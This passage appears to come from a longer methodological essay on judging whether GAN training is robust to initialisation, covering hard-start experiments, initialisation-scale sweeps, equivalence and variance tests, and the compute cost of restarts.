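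$$\Psi=\sum_{k}\min_{1\le i\le 10^4}\alpha\lVert x_i-C_k\rVert,$$

where $C_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$ and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. They describe the $x_i$ as true data samples, but these must be generated samples, since otherwise the score wouldn't depend on the generator. The average score was much worse for JS-GAN than for RS-GAN at several learning rates.

This score measures only how close the nearest sample comes to each centre. A generator that put one sample in 2,000 in a cluster, instead of the correct one in five, would still have at least one sample there 99% of the time. The difference between the losses therefore probably reflects clusters that JS-GAN missed almost completely, and the score would not reveal a badly uneven mix from RS-GAN.

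The number 50 can also be misleading, because the description doesn't make clear whether the repeats for a loss all began from the same pair of networks or each used a new pair. Repeats from the same pair measure how much training varies from one difficult start, while repeats from new pairs measure how well the loss works from difficult starts in general.

Sun and colleagues used a similar procedure for handwritten digits. RS-GAN's FID was at least 30 points better than JS-GAN's, a much larger gap than with random starting weights. In the talk slides *Global Landscape of GANs*, Sun (2020) says the aim is to "find one initial point to distinguish them". Such a point shows that JS-GAN has bad starts, but not that RS-GAN has none, because an experimenter looking for a point that separates the methods would pass over any where both fail or only RS-GAN does.

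### Were the starts equally difficult?

In the five-cluster experiment, each loss started from its own successful generator and its own collapsed discriminator. JS-GAN and RS-GAN therefore had different starting points, and JS-GAN's may have been harder. This choice is arguably reasonable, since a discriminator from a collapsed JS-GAN run is the kind that might arise in JS-GAN training. But if one loss recovers and the other doesn't, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the loss and how much to the starting point.

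The two missing runs, JS-GAN from RS-GAN's starting pair and RS-GAN from JS-GAN's, would separate the effect of the loss from that of the starting pair. If JS-GAN did badly from both pairs and RS-GAN did well from both, the loss would be the likely cause of the difference. If both losses did badly from JS-GAN's pair and well from RS-GAN's, the pair would be the likely cause.

When swapping the discriminators, the experimenter should first subtract the average score over real and generated samples from every score. Adding a constant to every score leaves the RS-GAN loss unchanged, but in JS-GAN the same constant could make the discriminator classify every sample as real, or every sample as generated.

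### Recovery from training on part of the data

Another way to create a difficult starting point is to train on incomplete data first. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann did this in *Generator Reversal* (2017) to test a GAN that keeps re-estimating the distribution of its noise input. Their method uses gradient descent to search for the noise vectors that best reproduce a sample of real images. It then draws new noise from around those vectors instead of from a fixed normal distribution.

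The data were a version of Stacked MNIST in which high digits were much more common than low ones. Kilcher and colleagues trained each model until it converged on images made only of the digits 6 to 9, which cover 64 of the 1,000 modes. They then switched to the full dataset and trained to convergence again. For comparison, they also trained each model on the full dataset from the beginning. BiGAN, one of the comparison methods, adds a network that maps images back to noise. The results are Inception Scores, where higher is better:

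| Method | After digits 6–9 only | After continuing on all digits | All digits from the beginning | Second score as a share of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 107 | 196 | 248 | 79% |
| BiGAN | 102 | 200 | 265 | 75% |
| Generator reversal | 99 | 289 | 291 | 99% |

The last column of scores is a control missing from the five-cluster version of the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Generator reversal scored best even from an ordinary start, so comparing the methods only after the difficult start would have mixed its general quality with its ability to recover. Comparing each method's scores from the two starts removes most of that problem. Kilcher and colleagues also used the same rule to create every difficult start, without looking at which method it hurt.

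The experiment has weaknesses too. Kilcher and colleagues report one figure per cell with no spread, so a 20% shortfall could be partly due to chance. They judged convergence by whether the images or the Inception Score were still improving, so a slow method could look stuck if they stopped too soon. In the first column, all three generators scored about 100, although a generator limited to 64 modes can't score above 64 if the classifier labels every digit correctly. Either the generators were already making other digits or the classifier mislabeled some images. Counting modes directly would have measured recovery more clearly.

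Researchers have also tested image classifiers from deliberately bad starting weights. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) produces such weights by copying each training image several times, blanking out random pixels, giving every copy a random label, and training the network until it has memorised the labels. The network then trains on the true labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) applied this kind of start to classifiers trained to resist manipulated images. Plain gradient descent ended with worse accuracy from the bad start than from a random one, but with data augmentation, weight decay and momentum, the two starts led to nearly the same accuracy. Recovery therefore depended on the whole training setup, and a GAN's penalties and learning rates could matter as much as its loss.

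Some difficult starting points guarantee that a particular method will fail. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) started a classifier from weights that fitted the training data perfectly but got only 48% of test images right. Ordinary gradient descent can't leave such a point because its gradients are zero there. Randomly changing the labels during training let the classifier leave, and its accuracy came within 1% of the ordinary result. This kind of test shows that the new method can escape, but it doesn't show how often the baseline would reach such a point by itself.

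### Choosing hard starts without favouring a method

Testing a new method only on the initialisations where the baseline failed favours the new method even if it is no better. Suppose methods A and B each fail on 20% of random initialisations, and their failures are unrelated. Out of 200 initialisations, A fails on about 40. B will fail on only about eight of those, so it appears to fix 80% of A's failures. A would appear to fix the same share of B's.

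Choosing starting points where baseline A failed also makes a plain rerun of A look like an improvement. Some of those failures come from unlucky data orders and training noise, so A will often succeed from the same weights when the other seeds change.

The remedy has three steps:

1. Train both methods from the same large set of initialisations, and record the hard starts of each.
2. Train both methods again from both sets of hard starts, with a new data order and new training noise.
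3. Train both methods from a set of fresh starts as well.

Here is an invented result, giving the failure rate in the second round:

| Method | A's hard starts | B's hard starts | Fresh starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 60% | 20% |

Method A failed on 100% of its own hard starts at first, by definition, but on only 60% when retested, with no change to the method. The remaining 60% shows that those weights really are bad for A. B does much better than A in the first column, and A has the same advantage over B in the second. Each method has its own bad starts, and neither is better overall. If B were more robust, it would have fewer hard starts of its own and would succeed on a larger share of A's than A did on B's.

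Rounding differences can also make a start's label as good or bad unreliable. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum from 50 fixed starts at different numerical precisions. Some starts led to a different final state when the precision changed, though the share of starts reaching each state, estimated from 1,000 starts, hardly changed. GAN training on a GPU also has rounding differences, so an experimenter should rerun a few of the hard starts with every seed unchanged to check that they fail again.

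Finding 40 hard starts by collecting the initial weights of failed runs takes about 200 runs if 20% of runs fail, but about 4,000 if 1% fail. These weights can also be reused only for methods with the same architecture. When failures are rare or architectures differ, a rule for making bad starts, such as training first on part of the data, is an alternative that takes less compute.

### Sweeping the scheme and the scale

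Another deliberate test, closer to ordinary practice, is to change the initialisation scheme. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) lists schemes that a sweep could include: Glorot (another name for Xavier), He, orthogonal, Fixup, and LSUV, which rescales each layer so that its output has unit variance. All of them draw random weights, so the sweep needs several seeds per scheme.

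GAN results depend on the initialisation scheme. Drawing weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 worked better than the Glorot or He schemes for both WGAN-GP and *Fisher GAN* (2017), which limits the size of the discriminator's scores. The generator's initialisation mattered more than the discriminator's. The He scheme sets the standard deviation to $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each neuron. A layer with 4×4 filters and 256 input channels has $n=4{,}096$, which gives 0.022, close to 0.02. The same layer with three input channels gets 0.20, ten times as large. Switching schemes can therefore change the initial weights a lot in some layers and very little in others.

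A scale sweep keeps the initialization scheme but multiplies its weights by a series of factors. For example, *Orthogonal Wasserstein GANs* (2019) starts each layer from an orthogonal matrix multiplied by $\lambda$, so the layer stretches every input by a factor of $\lambda$. Values above 1 worked better in that paper. The stretching compounds with depth. Ignoring the nonlinear steps between layers, eight layers with $\lambda=1.2$ stretch the signal by a factor of 4.3.

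*Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (2020) reports a sweep on CIFAR-10 that found two separate ranges of good scales, where the logarithm of the product of the layers' weight variances was about −70 to −60 and −50 to −40. A coarse sweep could miss one range, or sample both and wrongly suggest that every scale between them works. Networks initialized with the LeCun scheme, which sets the variance to $1/n$, were unstable at the wrong scale, so the plot shows each run's best score during training, which hides that instability. Each point is a single run, so some of the variation between points may be due to chance.

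A test of sensitivity to the scale of the initial weights should vary the scale separately for the two networks, with the failure rate reported at every scale. Testing every combination of five scales for each network, with ten seeds per combination, takes 250 runs. The experimenter also has to decide whether to retune the learning rate at each scale, because Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and weights of about 0.02, a step changes a weight by 1%, but with weights four times as large it changes it by only 0.25%. Keeping the learning rate fixed tests the recipe as users would run it, while retuning it tests whether the method can work at that scale at all.

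### What a pass or a failure means for ordinary training

A failure from an artificial start shows that the start is bad, but how much that matters depends on how often training reaches a similar point. Suppose one random draw in a thousand is bad in a certain way, and method A fails from such draws 90% of the time and method B 10%. This gap contributes only 0.08 percentage points to the difference between their overall failure rates. Testing only from such draws would show a large difference that few users would notice. Equal generator means are the extreme case, since every method fails there and no random draw produces them.

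A GAN can also reach a bad state during training. A discriminator may learn bad scores halfway through an ordinary run, and the pairs that Sun and colleagues built resemble that situation more than they resemble fresh random weights. The recovery test resembles training a GAN on one collection of images and then continuing on a broader one. For those situations, the results from artificial starts are more relevant than the failure rate from random weights.

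A failure from a difficult start doesn't prove that the start caused it, so the test should include easy starts. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example from outside GANs, a small simulation of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models, with three equally correct answers. When one answer started more probable than the others, training collapsed onto it in all five seeds. When all three started equally probable, training still collapsed every time, onto the first answer in three seeds and onto each of the others in one. The skewed start determined which answer training collapsed onto and made the collapse faster, but the method caused the collapse.

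Passing a test from artificial starts shows only that a method can recover from starts of that kind. RS-GAN recovered from a good generator paired with a bad discriminator, but in runs from random weights the generator is bad too, and other failures can come first. In the Stacked MNIST experiment by Huang and colleagues, for example, RpGAN with the $R_1$ penalty alone diverged early from random weights. A method could pass every test that starts from a trained generator and still diverge like this, so tests from difficult starts have to supplement runs from random weights.

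## What evidence shows that a method is insensitive to initialisation?

The evidence has to rule out an effect of the initial weights that is large enough to matter. Papers often report a few seeds, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that there is none. With so few runs, the test would have missed anything but a very large difference. For example, *A Controlled Benchmark of Quantum-Latent GAN Augmentation for Brain MRI* (Haider and Figini) concludes that a single initialisation doesn't explain the tie between its two generators, because no significance result changed across three generator seeds. The error is common elsewhere too. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles of one psychology journal, and almost all of those conclusions were based on a non-significant result.

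Checking that the experiment was large enough doesn't fix the argument. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined this practice in drug testing, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the product delivers about as much of the drug to the blood as the original. The usual rule declared two products equivalent if a test found no significant difference and had an estimated 80% chance of detecting one that mattered. In his example, the largest acceptable difference is 20 units. An observed difference of 10 passes the rule with a standard error of 6 but fails with a standard error of 2, even though the more precise experiment gives better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

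### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too big to ignore, and asks the data to disprove it. The experimenter first fixes an equivalence margin $\delta$, the largest difference that will still count as negligible. If $\hat\Delta$ is the observed difference between two average scores, the two statistics are

$$T_-=\frac{\hat\Delta+\delta}{SE},\qquad T_+=\frac{\hat\Delta-\delta}{SE},\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}},$$

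where $s$ is the between-run spread and $n$ the number of runs for each condition. A large $T_-$ rules out a true difference below $-\delta$, and a very negative $T_+$ rules out one above $\delta$. If both one-sided tests succeed at the 5% level, the two conditions are equivalent within the margin. The same decision comes from checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% on its own side.

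An experiment needs enough runs to show that two methods are equivalent. Lucic and colleagues reported mean FIDs on CIFAR-10 of 55.2 for WGAN and 55.8 for WGAN-GP, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 0.9, over 50 runs each. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.18 to −0.02, so the methods are equivalent within a margin of 1.65. With the same means and standard deviations from five runs each, the interval would run from −2.8 to 1.6. An ordinary test at the 5% level would find no significant difference in either case, but only the larger experiment shows that the difference is within the margin.

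A difference can also be both statistically significant and negligible. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* compares two groups whose average moods differ by 0.32 points, and treats differences smaller than 0.5 points as negligible. With 15 people per group, the difference is neither significantly above zero nor significantly below 0.5, so the data are inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the difference is significantly above zero and significantly below 0.5.

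Knopov and Shvai applied equivalence testing to trained networks, counting each training run as one observation. They revisited a comparison of two training methods that had differed by less than 0.006 on AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, where 1 is perfect. With two runs per method, the test had failed to show that the methods were equivalent within a margin of 0.01 (p = 0.33). Their simulations showed that it had only about a 3% chance of succeeding. Even if the two methods were identical, the test would have needed 12 runs of each for an 80% chance.

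### Choosing the margin

Schuirmann says the equivalence margin should be set by experts in medicine and drug development, "not by the statistician!" For a GAN, the margin can be based on a paper's claimed gain. On CIFAR-10, WGAN's average FID was 3.3 better than the non-saturating loss's. If changing the initialisation scheme could move the FID by 3.3, a difference in schemes could account for the whole gain. Half the gain, 1.65, is a reasonable margin, and it should be written into the paper's plan before the first run.

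The margin determines the amount of compute. When the true difference is zero, the formula Lakens gives for an 80% chance of success comes to

$$n\approx17.1\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per condition, where $\sigma$ is the between-run spread. With WGAN's spread of 2.3, a margin of 1.65 takes about 34 runs per scheme. For a GAN whose spread is 6% of its mean, which is typical of the Google Brain study, a margin of 5% of the mean takes 25 runs per scheme and a margin of 1% takes more than 600.

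Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis can set the margin to the smallest effect their resources let them test. This is honest if they state the margin, but a team with five runs would get a margin so wide that almost any GAN could pass. He also warns that the same margin in units of standard deviations means different things in different studies. This is a serious problem for a claim of insensitivity, because a method with a larger spread would get a wider margin. A margin in FID points, or as a percentage of the baseline's mean, avoids this problem.

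*The FID Lottery* recommends treating any FID gap below about 2% as inconclusive until several training seeds confirm it. That threshold is based on noise measured in flow-matching models on one dataset, and the noise in most GAN results is several times larger.

### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The spread is small | An upper confidence bound on the standard deviation, below the margin |
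| Failures are rare | An upper confidence bound on the failure rate, below the margin |
| It fails less often than the baseline | Fisher's exact test on the two failure counts |
| It varies less than the baseline | A Brown–Forsythe test, or a bootstrap comparison of the spreads |
| It varies no more or less than the baseline | An equivalence test on the two spreads |
| The initialisation scheme doesn't matter | Equivalence tests between schemes, on the mean and the failure rate |

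The first claim requires only an upper bound on the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, the one-sided 95% bound is 2.37 times the measured standard deviation with five runs, 1.65 times with ten and 1.20 times with 50. If the true spread is half the margin, ten runs give about an 80% chance that the bound falls below the margin. If the true spread is 80% of the margin, the same chance requires 67 runs.

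The last claim is the hardest to support. With three initialisation schemes, all three pairs must pass an equivalence test. Each test can still use the 5% level, because a false claim would require a pair that really differs to pass. Equal average FIDs are not enough, because the averages leave out diverged runs. Fifty-nine runs without a failure under each scheme would show, at the same level, that the failure rates differ by less than five percentage points.

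### Comparing failure counts

For a given total number of failures, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split between the methods at least as uneven as the one observed, if both were equally likely to fail. In the two-cluster test by Sun and colleagues with the narrowest networks, RS-GAN succeeded in all five runs and JS-GAN in three, so two of the ten runs failed. Of the 45 ways to choose which two runs fail, 10 put both in the JS-GAN group and 10 put both in the RS-GAN group, so the two-sided p-value is 20/45, or 0.44.

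| Runs per method | Successes | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 against 3 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 10 against 6 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 15 against 9 | 0.02 |

With three runs of each method, no result can be significant, because even three failures against none gives a p-value of 0.10. With five runs each, three failures against none gives 0.17, and a significant result takes at least four. If JS-GAN's true failure rate is 40% and RS-GAN's is zero, five runs of each would produce a significant result only 9% of the time, and 15 runs of each would do so 78% of the time.

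### Comparing spreads

The classical way to compare two spreads is to divide one variance by the other. Sun and colleagues' quarter-width networks have standard deviations of 4.38 for JS-GAN and 0.78 for RS-GAN, which gives a variance ratio of about 31. If each figure comes from three runs, the minimum they state, the ratio must exceed 39 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the p-value is 0.06. The 95% interval for the ratio of the standard deviations runs from 0.9 to 35. With four runs each, the threshold would fall to about 15 and the same ratio would be significant. The table doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't tell from it whether the difference is significant.

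This was also the most favourable of four comparisons. RS-GAN had the smaller spread at a quarter of the channels and in the bottleneck design, but the larger spread at full width and at half the channels. There is stronger evidence that RS-GAN scores better on average at a quarter of the channels, where a gap of 13 FID points gives a p-value of about 0.03 with only three runs per method.

A more basic problem with the variance-ratio test is that it is accurate only for normally distributed scores, even with large samples (Boos and Brownie, 2004, *Comparing Variances and Other Measures of Dispersion*). The error depends on the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is 3 for a normal distribution. At a kurtosis of 5, a one-sided test at a nominal 5% level gives a false alarm 12% of the time. GAN scores can have a much higher kurtosis. If 12% of runs fail badly, as in the earlier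 LSGAN illustration, the kurtosis is about 6.4 and the false-alarm rate about 16%. If 2% fail, the false-alarm rate is above 35%.

Boos and Brownie recommend the Brown–Forsythe test. It replaces every score by its distance from the median of its own group, then compares the average distances with an ordinary analysis of variance. When power matters more than simplicity, they recommend a bootstrap version with these steps:

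1. Subtract from each score the centre of its group, and pool the remainders from both methods.
2. Draw new groups at random from the pool, with replacement, and compute the test statistic.
3. Repeat many times, and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the real one.

Pooling matters because the simulated groups must have equal spreads, which is the hypothesis under test.

The Brown–Forsythe test is useless with three runs per method. Beasley mentions criticism of its low power in small samples of odd size. Power is low because the median of three scores is one of the scores, so one distance from the median in each group is always zero. Even if one method's runs were identical and the other's were a hundred FID points apart, the p-value could not fall below 0.116. With five runs each, this limit drops to 0.004. Detecting a twofold difference in spread with 80% power takes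 about 18 runs per method if scores are normally distributed, and more if they have heavy tails.

A paper may instead claim that a new method is as steady as an established one. A non-significant Brown–Forsythe test doesn't establish this. Mara and Cribbie (2017) argue in *Equivalence of Population Variances* that tests of this kind miss important differences when there are few observations and flag trivial ones when there are many, so researchers who collect more data become less likely to conclude that the spreads are equal. They propose testing whether the difference in spread is below a margin. The version that did best in their simulations used distances from the median and allowed the variance of those distances to differ between groups. For two normal distributions, showing that neither standard deviation is more than twice the other takes about 19 runs per method.

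### How robust were the GANs in the Google Brain study?

Lucic and colleagues called most of their models "relatively robust to random initialization" without giving a margin for the standard deviation as a share of the mean, so the claim can be checked against several. The one-sided bound for 50 runs puts the standard deviation below 10% of the mean in 24 of the 28 GAN entries in their table. The exceptions are LSGAN on CIFAR-10, the original loss on MNIST, and WGAN-GP on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Only seven entries clearly pass with a margin of 5%, so the claim holds at 10% but fails at 5%.

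Another reasonable standard is whether a single run of each method ranks two methods correctly, and the models aren't robust by this standard. If scores are normally distributed, one WGAN run beats one run with the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10 about 87% of the time, so comparing single runs would give the wrong order about 13% of the time. For WGAN and WGAN-GP, the order would be wrong about 40% of the time.

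The table shows only that, for one architecture and four small image datasets, with separate tuning for each dataset, new initial weights usually changed the best FID by less than 10% among the runs that worked. It supports no claim about failure rates, because the study removed outlier runs without giving their number. If none of the 50 runs had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.8%.

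### Evidence that looks better than it is

A method can perform consistently but badly. On CIFAR-10, BEGAN's FID varied less than WGAN's (its spread was 2.2% of the mean, against 4.2%), but its mean FID was worse (71.4 against 55.2). Almost every BEGAN run would be worse than almost every WGAN run. A claim of insensitivity should therefore come with a non-inferiority test, the half of an equivalence test that rules out that the new method is worse than the baseline by more than the margin.

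The spread between seeds can also shrink because the mean does. *The FID Lottery* retested its models with classifier-free guidance, which makes images follow their class label more closely, and tuned the guidance separately for each seed. The standard deviation between training seeds fell from 0.438 to 0.050, but the mean FID also fell, from 34.7 to 7.4. Relative to the mean, the spread only halved, from 1.26% to 0.67%. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, can understate the spread when FID is low, because even a perfect generator would not score zero. Lucic and colleagues compared 10,000 real CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 others and got an FID of 5.19. For a model at 6.2 ± 0.3, the spread is 5% of the mean but 30% of the mean's distance from 5.19, which is the part that better training could remove.

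Results that leave out failed runs show only how a method performs when training succeeds. Unequal tuning also biases a comparison, because a carefully tuned recipe is further from the settings where training breaks down. Lucic and colleagues point out that a fixed number of random search trials favours methods with fewer hyperparameters. They accept this bias because practitioners face the same search, but that reasoning doesn't justify tuning a new method while running the baseline at default settings.

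A method that is robust on one dataset may not be robust on another, as with WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the same applies to network sizes. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo found that enlarging their networks with the same settings often made training diverge. They fixed this by making the learning rate inversely proportional to the width. Repeated runs of the small model would not have revealed the problem. The ranking of two methods can also change with width. In the appendix by Sun and colleagues, the least-squares loss had a better FID than its paired version at full width (32.93 against 34.78) but a worse one at a quarter of the channels (48.63 against 42.86).

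Knopov and Shvai show that when all runs share one test set, a method may happen to suit that set, and this advantage doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows. This limits the claims that those runs can support. For FID, the shared set is the collection of real images used for comparison.

Most convergence proofs for GANs are local, meaning they only cover training that starts near an equilibrium. They therefore don't show that a method is insensitive to initialisation, though they are sometimes offered as evidence of robustness. Sun and colleagues criticise much of the earlier theory for being local. RpGAN with the $R_1$ penalty has a local convergence proof and still diverged on Stacked MNIST.

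### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Local convergence proof | Training that gets close enough to the solution will reach it |
| One successful run | The recipe can work |
| Five runs without a failure | The recipe doesn't fail more than 45% of the time |
| 25 runs without a failure | It fails less than 11% of the time, and its spread is known to within about 40% |
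| 59 runs without a failure, and a bound on the spread below the margin | It is insensitive to new draws from this scheme, for this recipe and dataset |
| The same under several schemes, with equivalence tests | The choice among those schemes doesn't matter |
| A crossed design, with several data orders for each set of weights | The weights have little effect under any of a range of data orders |
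| All of these, plus hard starts, on several datasets and network sizes | The method is insensitive in general, within the range tested |

The order is not strict. A crossed design with five sets of weights can show that good starts don't stay good under a new data order, but it gives little information about rare failures, whose rate 59 independent runs can bound. Hard starts reveal weaknesses that random draws miss, but don't show how often those weaknesses occur. A global convergence theorem would rank above every row for the model it covers. Existing theorems cover very simple or enormously wide GANs, so they give reason to expect robustness in a practical network but are not evidence of it.

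Most published claims of robustness rest on three to five runs. These claims can still be useful if their wording reflects the small number of runs. For example, if none of five runs failed, a paper can say that the failure rate is probably below 45%.

### If restarts are cheap

Someone who needs only one good generator may not care about sensitivity to initialisation, because they can train several networks and keep the best. Lucic and colleagues give this view some support. They found that with enough compute for tuning and restarts, a "bad" method can beat a "good" one trained on a smaller budget, and they propose comparing methods by the best FID each can reach with the same compute.

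On this view, sensitivity is a cost. If a recipe fails with probability $p$ and the failures are independent, one success takes $1/(1-p)$ runs on average. A 20% failure rate therefore adds 25% to the compute. If the user can spot a failing run after a fraction $f$ of its training, the total falls to

$$1+\frac{f\,p}{1-p}$$

full runs. With failures spotted a tenth of the way through, the extra cost is only 2.5%. At that price, a recipe that sometimes fails but gives better images when it works can be the sensible choice.

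The argument is weaker when failures appear late or are hard to see. Brock and colleagues' large GANs collapsed only after training had used most of the compute. A generator that has dropped a few modes may still produce excellent images, and a user who judges by eye will keep it. The failure rate is also uncertain. If five of 25 test runs failed, the observed rate would be 20%, but the true rate could be as high as 38%. Three attempts would all fail about 5% of the time at the higher rate, compared with 0.8% at the observed rate.

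Restarts are also a poor way to deal with ordinary spread between seeds. For the largest model in *The FID Lottery*, the luckiest seed needed 1 million training steps and the unluckiest needed 2 million. But finding the luckiest seed would mean training all 20 or so networks for 1 million steps each, about ten times the compute of using the unluckiest. Stopping the weaker networks early wouldn't help much, because early rankings predict the final ones poorly.

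A paper that relies on restarts should give every baseline the same total compute as its own method. It can then claim, for example, that the best of four runs reaches an FID below 10 at least 95% of the time. This can be tested by training many networks and counting how often four drawn at random include one with an FID below 10.
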